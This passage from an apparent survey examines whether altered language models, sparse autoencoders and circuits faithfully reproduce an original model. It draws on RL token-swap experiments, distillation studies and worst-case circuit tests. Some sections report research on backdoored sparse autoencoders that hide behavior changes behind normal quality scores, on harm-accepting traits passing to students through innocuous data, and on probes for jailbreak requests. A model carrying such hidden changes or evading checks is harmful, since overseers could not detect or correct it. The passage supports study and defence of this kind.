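| 2025 | SimpleRL | Original | 1.5% | 13 | 5.3% | over 14% |
| 2025 | SimpleRL | Altered | 4.7% | 31 | 12.7% | under 4% |
| 2025 | DAPO | Original | 6.5% | 230 | 5.0% | over 33% |
| 2025 | DAPO | Altered | 9.9% | 181 | 32.0% | under 4.5% |

On the 2024 problems, swapping in 38 tokens from the SimpleRL model was enough to triple the original model's accuracy. In the other direction, 29 tokens from the original were enough to erase the SimpleRL model's gain. Accuracy changed gradually with more swaps, and even the first few had a measurable effect. When the team swapped in DAPO's tokens at random positions instead of chosen ones, accuracy rose much more slowly.

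Many of the swapped tokens would look interchangeable to a human reader. The original model's replacements mostly made sense in context, but they still led the altered model away from correct solutions. A reader comparing the two models token by token might therefore dismiss differences that determine whether the solution is correct.

The share of tokens swapped understates how much of the answer changes, because the main model continues from every swapped token. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, ran a similar experiment with a smaller original model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 120 AIME problems. They used the altered model's top choice wherever it differed from the original's, at about 4% of tokens. Accuracy rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, compared with 19.3% for the altered model, so the swaps recovered 90.5% of the gain. The average answer grew from 3,248 tokens to 6,217,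 close to the altered model's 6,504.

A single token can have a large effect on accuracy. The altered model in this experiment usually began its answers with "Alright". When Zhang and colleagues made the original model begin with the same word and write the rest on its own, its accuracy rose from 10.0% to 13.2%, which was 35% of the full gain.

Two models with nearly the same accuracy can also behave differently. In a larger run, the combination of the two models was right on 19.0% of single attempts and the altered model on 19.8%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the combination solved 67.5% of the problems at least once and the altered model 61.4%. The combination's answers were more varied, so its repeated attempts were less likely to fail in the same way.

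Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, compared four pairs of Qwen models, each an original and an altered version. They found flips, where the two models' most probable tokens differ, at about 1–4% of positions. When they replaced the original's token at each flip with the altered model's choice, accuracy matched the altered model's exactly. This match was guaranteed because both models always took their most probable token, so replacing the original's token at every disagreement reproduces the altered model's answer. In a more informative control, they instead inserted random alternatives from the original's 20 most probable tokens, and accuracy was no better than the original's and often worse. Changing the token at those positions is therefore not enough to improve accuracy, and the choice of replacement matters.

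The mathematical bounds don't explain why so few swaps are enough. For a version of cross-sampling that uses KL divergence, *Sparse but Critical* proves a limit on how far the combined answers can diverge from the other model's. The limit is the threshold multiplied by the expected number of unswapped tokens. With a threshold of 0.03 nats and 1,000 unswapped tokens, the limit is 30 nats, well above the 2 nats where Pinsker's inequality becomes useless. The match in accuracy comes from experiments on mathematics problems, and other behaviors would need their own tests.

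### Rare tokens

Models also tend to differ more where the text contains rare words. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared small language models from the Pythia family, with 14 million to 410 million parameters. The models of each size had the same design but different random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices in training, such as the starting weights. For each size, they calculated the KL divergence between five models at 4,662 positions in ordinary text.

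At first, the models agreed because, before training, they all gave nearly equal probability to every token. They became more alike over roughly the first 256 training steps, as they learned how common each token is. Between about 256 and 2,000 steps, they began to use context and diverged sharply. Their loss kept falling throughout, so they were all getting better at predicting text while becoming less alike. After that, the larger models slowly became more alike again, but the smallest ones hardly did.

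The final averages hid a large difference between common and rare tokens. By the end of training, the models agreed fairly closely where the next token in the text was common, but where it was rare they were further apart than before training. They also agreed more on function words, such as "the" and "of", than on nouns, verbs and adjectives. Because function words are usually common, Fehlauer and colleagues also ran a regression on these properties together, and it supported the same conclusions.

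The sample was small and entirely in English, and the largest model was tiny by current standards. The models were also trained separately, so none is an altered version of another. Still, the result is a useful baseline for research on altered models. If an altered model differs from the original on rare tokens about as much as two training runs differ from each other, the difference may be weak evidence of the alteration's effect.

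The optimizer, the algorithm that turns a model's errors into changes to its weights, may be one cause of trouble with rare tokens. *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (Kar, 2026) analyzes the problem mathematically and tests it in small artificial setups. Each update lowers a rare token's score slightly if the token is absent from the batch of training text and raises it strongly if the token appears. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) adds these changes together, and they balance when the token's predicted probability equals its true frequency.

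Adam and RMSProp, two common optimizers, divide each push by a running average of the size of recent pushes. The average is highest just after the token appears, which weakens the upward push. It then shrinks while the token is absent, which strengthens the later downward pushes. The balance therefore settles below the token's true frequency. For RMSProp and a very rare token that appears at regular intervals, the ratio of predicted probability to true frequency approaches:

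κ / (2(e^(κ/2) − 1)),

where κ is the number of steps between appearances divided by the number of steps over which the optimizer averages. The ratio is 0.77 when κ is 1, 0.22 when κ is 5 and 0.03 when κ is 10. Lowering the learning rate, which makes every update smaller, doesn't help, because it shrinks the upward and downward pushes equally. In simulations where the token appeared at random intervals, the bias at high values of κ was even larger than the formula predicts.

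Kar also trained a small language model on artificial data with 2,048 different tokens. With Adam averaging over about 20 steps, the model gave the rarest tokens a probability that was, on average, about one-fifteenth of their true frequency. With Adam averaging over about 1,000 steps, the probability was 0.94 times the true frequency. A 15-fold underestimate adds 2.7 nats to the loss each time the token appears, but if the token makes up only one in 100,000, the mean loss rises by less than 0.00003 nats.

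No one has yet shown that this matters in large language models, and Kar leaves the question open. Developers typically train large models on batches of millions of tokens. With a batch of one million and the 20-step average, κ exceeds 1 only for tokens rarer than one in 20 million. Fine-tuning often uses much smaller batches. With 4,096 tokens per batch, the threshold is about one in 82,000, and a substantial part of the vocabulary can be rarer than that. A fine-tuned model could therefore underestimate the probability of rare tokens that the original predicted well.

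### Differences that a second model can learn

Small differences in wording can also carry a behavior from one model to another. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on answers from a "teacher" model. Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, trained two teachers from Qwen3-32B, one to accept the risk of harm to people when its goals called for it and the other to avoid that risk. The teachers scored 74.0% and 74.5% on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, but in simulated workplace decisions they avoided the harmful option 25% and 56% of the time.

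Both teachers then answered the same science and mathematics questions, and Tang and Yen kept only the correct answers. The questions and answers contained no harmful requests or refusals, but the students trained on them still moved toward their teacher's behavior. Qwen2.5-7B avoided harm 59% of the time after learning from the harm-avoiding teacher and 31% of the time after learning from the harm-accepting one.

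At about 2% of positions, the teacher that wrote the answer chose its most probable token, but the other teacher's most probable token was different. This is a share of positions, not of KL divergence. As in the Qwen team's study, these differences depended on context as well as on the word. "How" was at such a position in 35% of its appearances in the harm-accepting teacher's answers, but never in the harm-avoiding teacher's.

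To test how much the 2% of positions where the teachers disagreed contributed to the difference between the students, Tang and Yen left those positions out of the students' training loss. The gap between the two Qwen2.5-7B students fell from 27.7 to 19.6 percentage points, or by 29%. With Granite-4.1-8B as the student, it fell from 23.5 to 9.5 points, or by 59%. When they left out the same number of random positions instead, the gaps were 27.1 and 26.1 points. The positions where the teachers disagreed therefore had a disproportionate influence. But most of the gap remained for Qwen2.5-7B, so a researcher who looked only at those positions would miss much of what the students learned.

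*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) compares the probabilities that a model gives to the same text under biased and neutral prompts. Five tokens in each sequence accounted for, on average, 71% of the total absolute difference for a prompt that encouraged malicious answers, and 67% for a prompt that gave the model a fondness for owls.

### Widespread changes and formatting

Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, changed Qwen2.5-32B at many more positions than DAPO did. The Qwen team fine-tuned the model on 42,000 examples from a collection of another model's reasoning. Compared with DAPO, this raised the divergence throughout the answer and moved more of the model's top choices outside the original's top three. The comparison includes only one fine-tuned model, which learned from another model's writing, while the DAPO model learned from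 its own attempts. It therefore doesn't show whether the training method or the source of the text made the difference.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always produce changes concentrated at a few token positions. *Rebellious Student* (2026) compares several reinforcement-learning methods and reports that one of them, RLRT, produces high divergence at far more positions than the more common GRPO. A researcher therefore has to measure how concentrated the changes are in each altered model.

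Even when a few positions stand out, they may be unimportant. The February 2026 study *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* compared a stable release of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a later preview. One version answered requests from real users, and the researchers calculated the KL divergence between the two versions at each token, using the 20 most probable tokens. They divided it by the sum of the models' entropies to favor places where both models were confident but disagreed. At the highest-scoring positions, they sampled 20 short continuations from each model.

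The differences were mostly low-level, such as formatting and minor wording. In one mathematics answer, all 20 continuations from the preview opened a formula with two dollar signs, which put it on its own line in the typesetting language LaTeX, while all 20 from the stable release used only one. In an answer offering anniversary messages, the preview used headings where the stable release used bold text.

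Formatting differences can produce high KL divergence because models are often very consistent about formatting. If one model always opens a formula with two dollar signs and the other always uses one, their divergence at that position is very large, even though the reader gets the same formula. Ranking positions by divergence would put the dollar signs far ahead of the harmful answer that became a thousand times more likely.

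This result is limited evidence against token-level comparison. The two Gemini versions did differ in formatting, with tables appearing in 0.7% of the stable release's answers and 13.9% of the preview's. The researchers knew of no more serious difference that the method should have found. They also looked only at the highest-scoring positions, and their score was designed to pick out confident disagreements. It could therefore miss changes from reinforcement learning, which are often largest where the original model is unsure.

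Differences that look trivial can also matter in combination. Zhang and colleagues examined 9,099 swaps in correct answers to problems that the original model had failed on all 16 attempts. Ordinary wording changes made up 75% of the swaps, and LaTeX formatting another 12%. Words such as "Wait", often associated with careful reasoning, made up only about 2%. The experiment didn't test the swaps one by one, so some may have had no effect. But adding "Wait" by a fixed rule lowered the original model's accuracy from 10.0% to 4.5%, so adding the more obvious signs of careful reasoning was not enough to produce it.

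To test whether a difference matters, a researcher can swap the token, let the model finish its answer, and check the answer for the behavior. This still requires prompts where the behavior can appear. The Gemini study also examined a model, taken from an earlier paper, that had been trained to assume its user is a woman. The model showed this assumption when asked what to wear to a wedding. But two methods that compared whole answers to 1,000 ordinary requests failed to detect it, and only 57 of those requests were likely to reveal it.

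## Sparse autoencoders with high loss recovered and changed behavior

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstructs a model's activations imperfectly, so replacing the activations with its output changes the model a little at every position. Most SAE papers measure the damage as loss recovered on ordinary text. A few researchers have also tested the altered models on programming problems or exam questions, and some models with high loss recovered did very badly. This evidence comes from only a handful of models, and the loss and task tests mostly used different kinds of text.

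### Loss tests and task tests

Researchers first insert an SAE at one layer and calculate loss recovered on ordinary text. Then they leave the SAE in place, have the model answer task questions, and grade its answers the same way as the original model's. The model writes these answers without teacher forcing, so its errors can affect the rest of the answer.

*Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (Ahlers, Passon and colleagues, 2026) used 139 problems from HumanEval, a benchmark in which a model writes short Python functions and a program tests them. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct solved 67.6% of the problems without an SAE. The researchers then inserted publicly available SAEs at each of the model's 32 layers, one at a time, and the median pass rate across layers was 20.1%. Loss recovered was between 96% and 99% at the three layers where they calculated it.

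They ran the same tests on two other models:

| Model | Loss recovered at three layers | Median pass rate with an SAE | Range across all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 98.6%, 96.8%, 96.1% | 20.1% | 0–68.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B Instruct | 98.8%, 99.3%, 94.7% | 66.2% | 33.8–74.8% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 21.5%, 63.8%, 76.8% | 63.7% | 48.9–71.9% |

The Llama SAEs scored far better on loss recovered than the Qwen SAEs, but the Qwen model still solved most of the problems and the Llama model usually didn't.

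Several differences between the two tests could explain part of this. The Llama SAEs were trained on the base model, which Meta had trained only to predict text, while the tests used a version further trained to follow instructions. An SAE trained on the base model may handle web pages well but chat-style coding requests badly. This can't be the whole explanation, because the Qwen SAEs were also trained on a base model.

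The loss test used 128-token passages from web pages, but a coding problem with its solution can be longer. An SAE trained on 128-token passages may keep the loss low up to about 200 tokens and do much worse after that.

In the coding test, the SAE also replaced activations only from the last token of the prompt onward, so the model read nearly all of the problem with its activations unchanged. That should have made the test easier and may be one reason the Qwen model did so well despite its low loss recovered.

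The most serious limitation is that loss recovered and pass rate are both known for only three of Llama's 32 layers. The pass rate ranged from 0% with the SAE at the worst layer to 68.3% at the best, slightly above the original model's, so the median doesn't show how the model performed at those three layers. Ahlers and colleagues also caution that the SAEs differ in design between models, which makes comparisons hard to interpret.

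A large drop in coding would be possible even without these problems, because a program can fail on one wrong token. Delisle and Tan inserted their own SAEs into nine models, and the loss of Llama-3.1-8B rose by 0.089 nats from 2.725. This rise lowers the typical probability of the correct token by 8.5%. If the same rise applied to every token of a 100-token program, the altered model would be over 7,000 times less likely to write that exact program. The pass rate would fall by much less, because many other programs would pass the same tests, but we can't tell how much from the loss alone.

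Ahlers and colleagues also found that a deliberately modified SAE can keep nearly the same quality scores while changing the model's behavior.

In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) found an even sharper contrast in LLaVA-NeXT 7B, a model that answers questions about images. They trained SAEs for five of its layers on 1.2 million captioned images. On captions held back from training, loss recovered was fairly competitive with published results for text-only models. They then tested the altered model on three benchmarks of questions about images.

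Accuracy fell slightly when the SAE replaced only the activations at image tokens. When it replaced the activations at all tokens, accuracy fell almost to chance, and the model no longer gave coherent answers.

Rajaram and colleagues think the likely cause is a distribution shift between the SAEs' training data and the benchmarks. The training data consisted mainly of captions with simple instructions, while the benchmarks consisted of complex multiple-choice questions. The loss test also used captions, so it could not reveal the problem.

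This explanation is plausible but untested. The SAEs were also very sparse, with about five active features per token, so their errors may have built up as the model wrote its answers. Measuring the altered model's loss on the benchmark questions would help to separate the two explanations. A large rise in loss would point to the unfamiliar text rather than to accumulated errors.

### Converting a rise in loss into training compute

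Some interpretability researchers argue that loss recovered is misleading even on familiar text, because it compares the SAE with deleting a whole layer's activations, and almost any SAE looks good by that comparison. Readers also can't calculate how much the SAE increased the loss unless the paper reports the original loss and the loss after deletion.

The rise in nats is easier to interpret, but how much it matters depends on the starting loss. A rise from 4.5 to 5 nats is a modest setback for a weak model, but a rise from 1.5 to 2 is much worse, because lowering the loss by half a nat takes far more training compute when a model is already good. Critics of loss recovered therefore prefer to convert the rise into training compute, as Gao and colleagues proposed.

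By this measure, the results look poor. One estimate is that inserting a typical SAE makes a model perform only as well as one trained with 1% to 10% of the compute. The best result behind that estimate, 10%, came from inserting an OpenAI SAE with 16 million features into GPT-4. These figures are for one SAE at one layer, and researchers who study circuits often need SAEs at several layers at once, which could degrade the model further.

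To make the conversion, a researcher needs a scaling curve, which describes how loss falls as training compute rises. A common form has a floor E, the loss that would remain with unlimited compute because text is partly unpredictable. If the part of the loss above the floor shrinks in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15, then the altered model's loss corresponds to this share of the original's compute:

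share = ((altered loss − E) / (original loss − E))^(−1/0.15).

The power here is only an illustration, but the example shows how sensitive the answer is to the assumed loss floor. In Delisle and Tan's Llama-3.1-8B result, loss rises from 2.725 to 2.814 nats. With a floor of 1.7 nats, the altered model is equivalent to one trained with 57% of the compute. With a floor of 2.5 nats, the figure is 11%. The floor depends on the text and nobody can observe it directly, so two researchers could disagree about whether the same rise in loss is equivalent to losing about half of the training compute or nearly all of it.

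Even people who agree with the argument say finding the right curve is hard. Conmy, a co-author of *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, objects that the conversion takes a lot of work because it requires information about smaller models as well as the SAE. He also points out that SAEs at different places in a model aren't comparable. Replacing the output of an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, barely affects the loss, while replacing the residual stream affects it most.

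A defender of the conversion replied that smaller models need little compute compared with the large one, and that many model families already include them. The problem with different places in the model affects every measure based on reconstruction. Conmy later withdrew this second objection because researchers could rescale the compute figure for each place, just as loss recovered rescales the loss. He still regards the conversion as a compute-intensive supplement to loss recovered, not a replacement. A remedy that takes less compute is to publish the raw losses so that readers can choose their own scale.

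People also disagree about whether the lost compute matters. An SAE might still help explain a model even if inserting it does a lot of damage. Someone studying one narrow task doesn't need an SAE that works on the whole web, and could measure how well the altered model does that task. But keeping 80% of a model's accuracy at programming is probably much harder than recovering 80% of its loss on web text. The Llama results are consistent with this.

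Scale matters most because of rare abilities. Models predict much of a text from common patterns, such as grammar and frequent phrases, which even weak models learn. If an SAE destroyed 95% of the mechanisms in GPT-4, the remaining 5% might still predict most common tokens about right. The loss would then rise only modestly, even though most of what distinguishes GPT-4 from a weaker model would be gone. By one rough estimate, an explanation has to account for about 98% of GPT-4's advantage over simple word statistics before it does better than GPT-3.5.

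Expressing a small rise in loss as an equivalent loss of training compute can better convey how serious it may be. But this figure is calculated from the same average loss, so it can't show which abilities an altered model has lost. For example, a smaller model and a model with an SAE inserted could have the same loss, but the smaller model might fail on obscure facts and the one with the SAE on long programs.

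### Why SAEs learn common patterns first

An SAE has a limited number of features, and training pushes it to use them where they reduce the average error most. Suppose it has room for one more. One candidate would reduce the squared error by 0.01 on a tenth of all tokens, which lowers the average by 0.001. Another would reduce it by 1 on one token in 100,000, which lowers the average by 0.00001. Training favors the first because it lowers the average 100 times as much, although the second reduces the error 100 times as much on the tokens where it is active.

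In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) cite a large SAE for one of Anthropic's Claude models. The SAE had features for some San Francisco neighborhoods but none for smaller places such as individual coffee shops. The researchers who trained it estimated that an SAE may need a billion features to reliably capture a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

SAEs for smaller models use much of their capacity to reconstruct individual common tokens. In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) studied a widely used set of SAEs for OpenAI's GPT-2 Small. They gave the model single tokens with no other text and found that the more common a token was in web text, the more accurately the SAE reconstructed its activations. They estimate that 35–45% of the features mostly reconstruct common single tokens, and that almost 70% reconstruct common pairs of tokens. These features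 may reflect the statistics of the training text more than how the model works.

Dooms and Wilhelm address this by giving the SAE a lookup table that stores a vector for every token. The table supplies a rough reconstruction based on the token alone, so the features only have to represent what the context adds. On GPT-2 Small, these SAEs matched the accuracy of ordinary ones with about 25% fewer active features. At one layer of the larger Pythia-1.4B, the loss rose by 4.5% with the table and 7.6% without it. They stopped training the Pythia SAEs early to save compute, so the difference might shrink with more training.

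A dominant direction in the activations, like the one in Qwen-2.5-7B, can have a similar effect to a common token. Delisle and Tan passed the dominant direction through unchanged and trained the SAE only on the rest. This reduced the increase in loss from 0.115 to 0.065 nats (44%) for Qwen, but by only 1–11% for their other eight models, which included Llama and Gemma.

Neither method gives extra weight to rare concepts. Muhamed and colleagues tried to do this by changing what training minimizes. Their method, tilted risk minimization, replaces the average loss over N examples with:

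(1/t) × ln((e^(tL₁) + e^(tL₂) + … + e^(tL_N)) / N),

where L₁ to L_N are the SAE's losses on the examples and t is the tilt. These losses combine reconstruction error with the sparsity penalty, and aren't the language model's prediction losses. As t approaches zero, the formula gives the ordinary average. As t grows, it approaches the largest single loss.

Suppose three examples have a loss of 1 and a fourth has a loss of 5. The ordinary average is 2, but the formula gives 3.7 with a tilt of 1 and 4.9 with a tilt of 10. A tilt of 1 also raises the fourth example's share of the influence on the next training update from 25% to 95%.

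The researchers first tested the idea on a model with one million parameters that writes children's stories. Their SAEs had only 64 features, so competition for space was strong. They set the tilt to one billion, which in practice means minimizing the worst loss in each batch. Compared with ordinary training, this lowered the maximum error and the error on rare tokens but slightly raised the average error, so the tilted SAE would look worse if judged by average error alone.

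They ran a more realistic test with Gemma-2B on physics text. They used 9,200 tokens of physics papers to search a web collection for similar text, then fine-tuned a general-purpose SAE on the 13.9 million tokens they retrieved. They counted a token as covered if it was among the ten tokens that some feature most strongly promoted in the model's output. The SAE fine-tuned on physics text covered many more of the rare tokens in physics papers than one trained further on the full web collection.

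Adding a tilt shifted the SAE's coverage further toward rare tokens, and larger tilts shifted it more. This comparison was relative, so it shows that rare tokens made up a larger share of what the SAE covered, but not how many rare tokens it covered in total or whether the altered model handles them better.

At the usual levels of sparsity, the tilted and untilted SAEs had about the same effect on the language model's average loss. So two SAEs can differ in how well they represent rare concepts and still look almost the same by this standard test. Tilting made training slower and less stable, and it tended to produce broader features, which are better for detecting a concept than for controlling it precisely.

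The clearest practical gain came from choosing better training data for the SAEs, without tilt. Muhamed and colleagues used SAEs to correct a classifier that sorted short biographies into professors and nurses. All the professors in the classifier's training data were men and all the nurses were women, so it had learned to rely on gender. Removing gender-related features from the model's activations should make it rely on profession instead.

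In the worst of four groups (male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses), the uncorrected classifier was right 24.4% of the time. Removing features from general-purpose SAEs raised this to 76.0%, and using SAEs fine-tuned on similar biographies raised it to 88.5%. Overall accuracy was 88.5% with the general SAEs and 90.2% with the fine-tuned ones, so the average hid most of the improvement that fine-tuning made in the worst group.

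The specialized SAEs' advantage nearly disappeared when the researchers retrained the classifier after removing the features. Worst-group accuracy was then 89.0% with the general SAEs and 89.5% with the specialized ones. The gap was larger when the SAEs had too few features to begin with. After the researchers cut the SAEs to an eighth of their size, worst-group accuracy after retraining was 57.1% with the general SAEs and 88.5% with the specialized ones.

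### Harmful requests and unreliable benchmarks

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs preserve information that matters for safety. They wanted to detect harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B, including requests disguised with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. They mainly used a linear probe, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of the model's activations.

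They trained the probes on about 4,000 requests and tested them on new requests of the same kind. They also built a harder test of 3,850 requests from other sources, with jailbreaks the probes had never seen. This test also included harmless requests that look dangerous, such as a request only to repeat a harmful text in capital letters.

They scored each probe by the probability that it rates a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. A probe on the original activations scored 1.0 on the familiar kind of request and 0.999 on the harder test. A probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction of those activations scored 0.002 lower on familiar requests and 0.048 lower on the harder test.

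The SAE had therefore discarded information that mattered for new jailbreaks but hardly at all for familiar requests. A researcher who tested only familiar requests would have concluded that the reconstruction was almost perfect. Fine-tuning the SAE on chat conversations reduced the loss on the harder test, but only to 0.039.

Probes that used a few SAE features directly had the same weakness. With about 20 features, they worked well on familiar requests but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the harder test. The DeepMind team had expected the opposite, because a probe restricted to a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed about half of the gap. Partly because of these results, the team gave basic research on SAEs a lower priority.

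The team suggests that the SAE may lack features for parts of the concept, or that "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. SAE features did help the team notice that only the harmless training examples contained questions. The team then removed this accidental clue, which probably helped the linear probes as well.

These tests measure what information the activations contain, not how the model answers. A model might still refuse a harmful request after an SAE has removed some of the evidence of harm, or it might stop refusing even though a probe can still detect the harm. To find out how the SAE affects refusals, a researcher would have to insert it, send the new jailbreaks to the altered model, and count the refusals.

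Specialized benchmarks for SAEs are one alternative to average loss, but some of them are unreliable too. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examined six of the tests in SAEBench, the standard collection. Chanin repeated the tests with different random seeds, tracked the scores as SAEs trained, and ran some of the tests on artificial activations made from 16,384 known features. Because those features are known, researchers can check directly how well an SAE has found them.

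Two of the tests did badly. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) measures how well a researcher can correct a biased classifier by removing SAE features, much as in the experiment with professors and nurses. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) measures whether removing features affects one category without affecting others. With some settings, both scores got worse as SAEs trained for longer. On the artificial data, SCR ranked a perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones. Chanin recommends against using either test.

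This weakens part of the evidence about modified SAEs, because Ahlers and colleagues used SCR and TPP among their quality scores. Both scores are unreliable, so small changes in them are weak evidence about whether the SAE's quality has changed. The audit doesn't affect the finding that loss recovered changed only slightly for the Llama and Gemma SAEs.

Plain reconstruction error distinguished one SAE from another best, and none of the specialized tests was as stable. That makes it a good tool for comparing designs, but even a consistent ranking can miss a rare failure. Chanin also defines a good SAE as one whose features match meaningful directions in the activations, which is a different goal from preserving the model's behavior. The real-model tests of training used only Gemma-2-2B, and harmful requests weren't tested.

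### Widespread errors and acceptable differences

An experiment on GPT-2 Small is evidence against the pattern that the results so far might suggest, where inserting an SAE leaves most predictions alone and badly damages a few. The experiment used SAEs for the residual stream and about two million tokens of text. It compared replacing each activation with the SAE's reconstruction to replacing it with a random point at the same distance from the original, so both replacements had the same squared error.

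With the SAE's reconstruction, the KL divergence from the original model, averaged over the text, was 2.2 to 4.5 times as high as with the random replacement, depending on the layer. The rise in loss was 2 to 4 times as high. For SAEs on the output of attention layers, the ratio for KL divergence was only 0.9 to 1.7. SAE errors in the residual stream therefore lie in directions that the rest of the model is unusually sensitive to, unlike random noise.

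A histogram of the KL divergences showed that the whole distribution had shifted upward, so the higher mean wasn't due to a few outliers. The tokens with the largest excess damage had no obvious pattern, and the excess wasn't correlated with how rare a token was.

This is evidence against the idea that SAEs fail only on rare tokens. It is consistent with Dooms and Wilhelm's finding that SAEs reconstruct common tokens more accurately, because the experiment compared replacements that had equal error. If an SAE makes a larger error on a rare token, the random replacement gets an equally large error, and the excess damage may stay the same.

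The whole distribution can shift and still have a severe tail. At individual positions, each tested with 500 random replacements, many of the SAE's reconstructions were about as damaging as the random ones, and many others were far worse. Tokens with damaging reconstructions at one layer tended to have them at other layers too, so some contexts are consistently hard for SAEs to represent.

Small, widespread errors may matter as much as rare ones when a model writes long answers, because they accumulate. Letting the model finish its answer would be more useful for finding these failures than looking for the worst positions.

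Some researchers question whether an SAE should reproduce every detail of the model's output. If the original model gives the correct token a much higher probability than the altered model, the SAE has probably missed something worth explaining. If the two models differ only in how they spread the remaining probability over unlikely tokens, the difference may be noise that an explanation should leave out. On this view, a change in loss is a reasonable measure because it ignores such differences, and KL divergence is a reasonable compromise because it gives little weight to tokens that had low probability under the original model.

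Rare behavior can be hard to distinguish from noise. When a model is confidently wrong, a researcher might want to know why, even though the wrong token never appears in the text. The harmful answer that became a thousand times more likely in the earlier example could also be mistaken for noise.

People on both sides of this dispute want a baseline for how much difference is harmless. Researchers could use the random replacements in the GPT-2 experiment, or compare two training runs that differ only in their random seeds. Either baseline would help them decide whether a typical difference is larger than noise, but it couldn't show that a change in the probability of a harmful answer is safe to ignore, because that depends on what the answer is and how many people ask for it.

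## Circuits tested on their worst inputs

A circuit is a narrower explanation than an SAE because it covers a single task. Researchers can therefore test it on thousands of prompts that follow one template, and they usually report its average faithfulness. In 2024, some began to examine the prompts on which circuits do worst. They found that a well-known circuit can match the original model on most prompts and confidently give a different answer on others. But some of these differences come from how researchers test circuits, so a bad score on one prompt doesn't always mean that the circuit is missing something.

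### Replacing everything outside the circuit

The most studied circuit performs indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters. The task is to finish sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the correct name, "Mary". Wang and colleagues traced the circuit by hand and found 26 attention heads, the units that make up attention layers. Roughly, some heads detect the repeated name, others steer the model away from it, and others copy the remaining name to the output.

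Setting all activations outside the circuit to zero can put the model in a state that never occurs in normal use. Many researchers therefore use resample ablation, which replaces those activations with ones from another prompt.

The researcher runs the model on a replacement prompt, such as the same sentence with three different names, and saves every component's output, then runs it on the clean prompt, the one under test. For every connection outside the circuit, the researcher subtracts the sender's clean-prompt output from the receiver's input and adds the sender's replacement-prompt output. Connections inside the circuit stay as they are. One head can therefore send information about Mary and John to one component and information about the replacement names to another. If the circuit is complete, the replacement prompt should hardly affect the answer.

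Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, set out the first circuit test built around the inputs on which circuits perform worst. In the same month, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, also advised researchers to check the worst case as well as the average.

### A million pairs of prompts

Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso tested published circuits for the IOI, "greater-than" and "docstring" tasks. In the greater-than task, GPT-2 Small completes a sentence such as "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" so that the second year is later than the first. In the docstring task, a four-layer model reads a Python function and predicts which parameter the function's documentation should describe next.

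For each task, they paired each of 1,000 clean prompts with each of 1,000 replacement prompts, and measured the KL divergence between the original model's output and the circuit's on all million pairs. The replacement for a sentence about a kiss at the house might therefore be about a drink in the garden. They also ran a test with matched pairs, as in the original data, where the two IOI prompts differ only in the names.

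| Task | Pairs | Mean (nats) | 99th percentile (nats) | Maximum (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Mixed | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| IOI | Matched | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | Mixed | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Docstring | Matched | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | Mixed | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Greater-than | Matched | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

The means for mixed pairs are already large. If the original model is certain of the next word, a divergence of 5.15 nats means that the circuit gives that word a probability of about 0.6%. The circuit does badly on most mixed pairs and much worse on some, so this test isn't an example of a small average hiding a large gap.

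Free mixing is part of the reason, because the components outside the circuit carry the wrong place and object as well as the wrong names. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend the choice by arguing that the published explanation of IOI doesn't depend on the place or object. But a circuit that explains how the model chooses between two names may not explain how it knows that a name comes next. In the worst IOI pair, Sean gives a basketball and the original model predicts "Tiffany", but the circuit predicts "them". That would fit the replacement prompt, in which Samuel and Adam go to the garden and Daniel gives a drink.

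The matched IOI pairs are closer to having a good average with a bad tail. Their median divergence is 0.42 nats, but the worst pair's is 15 standard deviations above the mean.

### What the worst inputs have in common

Romantic objects are common among the failures. The IOI prompts use eight objects, and six of the ten worst mixed pairs involve a kiss or a necklace. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because all four pairs with a kiss use the same clean prompt, and the remaining four of the ten involve a basketball.

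The matched pairs are more convincing. The paper lists ten bad cases, each with a different clean prompt, and seven of them involve a kiss or a necklace. The circuit confidently predicted the repeated name every time, for example that Jacob gave a necklace to Jacob. However, Rachel is the giver in four of the ten, so the names may matter too.

When the researchers grouped all the mixed pairs by object, "kiss" and "necklace" did especially badly at the high percentiles, but so did some other combinations of object and place. The researchers suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts, but they didn't test this.

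In the docstring task, seven of the ten worst mixed pairs share one replacement prompt, a function with a parameter named "file". In all seven, the circuit predicted "file", although that parameter wasn't in the clean prompt. Components outside the circuit evidently carry information about parameter names. But because all seven failures involve the same replacement prompt, it is hard to tell whether the word "file" or something else in that prompt caused them, and the researchers couldn't confirm a general pattern.

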